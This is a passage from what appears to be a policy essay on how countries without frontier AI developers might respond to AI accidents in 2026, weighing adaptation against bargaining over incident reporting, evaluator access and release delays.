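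The accidents of 2026 are an early test of the argument Chatham House published in March. The Medicare breach caused little lasting damage, affected one country and had an identifiable culprit, so it met few of the argument's conditions for international action. Australia announced its own regulator, and other governments signed declarations. These responses fit the argument, but they are little evidence of how governments would respond to a larger accident. An attack that shut down hospitals in Europe but left America untouched might produce the same quarrels over blame as COVID-19.

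A more basic objection is that the first serious loss of control might do damage that no later agreement could repair. Wilkinson and colleagues partly anticipate this by stressing that a crisis is not desirable. Preparation is worth the small effort either way, but it would be a poor reason to postpone rules that governments could adopt today.

### Adapting or setting terms

When it comes to training, there is a strong case that countries without a frontier developer can only adapt. No coalition of customer countries can see inside a laboratory in California or Hangzhou, and complying with a demand to halt development would cost a developer far more than it earns from them. The US government might also respond with tariffs, as Trump has threatened to do over European fines. Market rules would not stop a criminal from using an open-weight model that nobody sells. Goodwin argues that Europe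 should put more effort into innovation, since a country with nothing to offer has little to bargain with.

The case for setting terms is stronger when a demand is easy to meet and a developer can meet it once for the whole group. Prompt warning of incidents is the best candidate. A company that already has to report serious breaches to the EU within five days could send the same report to Australia, Canada and Kenya with almost no extra work, and it would struggle to justify giving up markets that make up 15% of the world economy to avoid doing so. Giving outside evaluators access is harder because it exposes secrets, but one trusted tester could serve the whole group. Delaying releases would be harder still, since competitors could use the time.

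Adaptation and bargaining also support each other. If a government can run its essential services on a model it has already downloaded, it can reject a developer's terms even if the developer then withdraws. Without that fallback, it will probably accept whatever terms the developer offers. If Australia's planned regulator adopts reporting rules, the call's other supporters could copy them word for word without waiting for the United States or China to agree.
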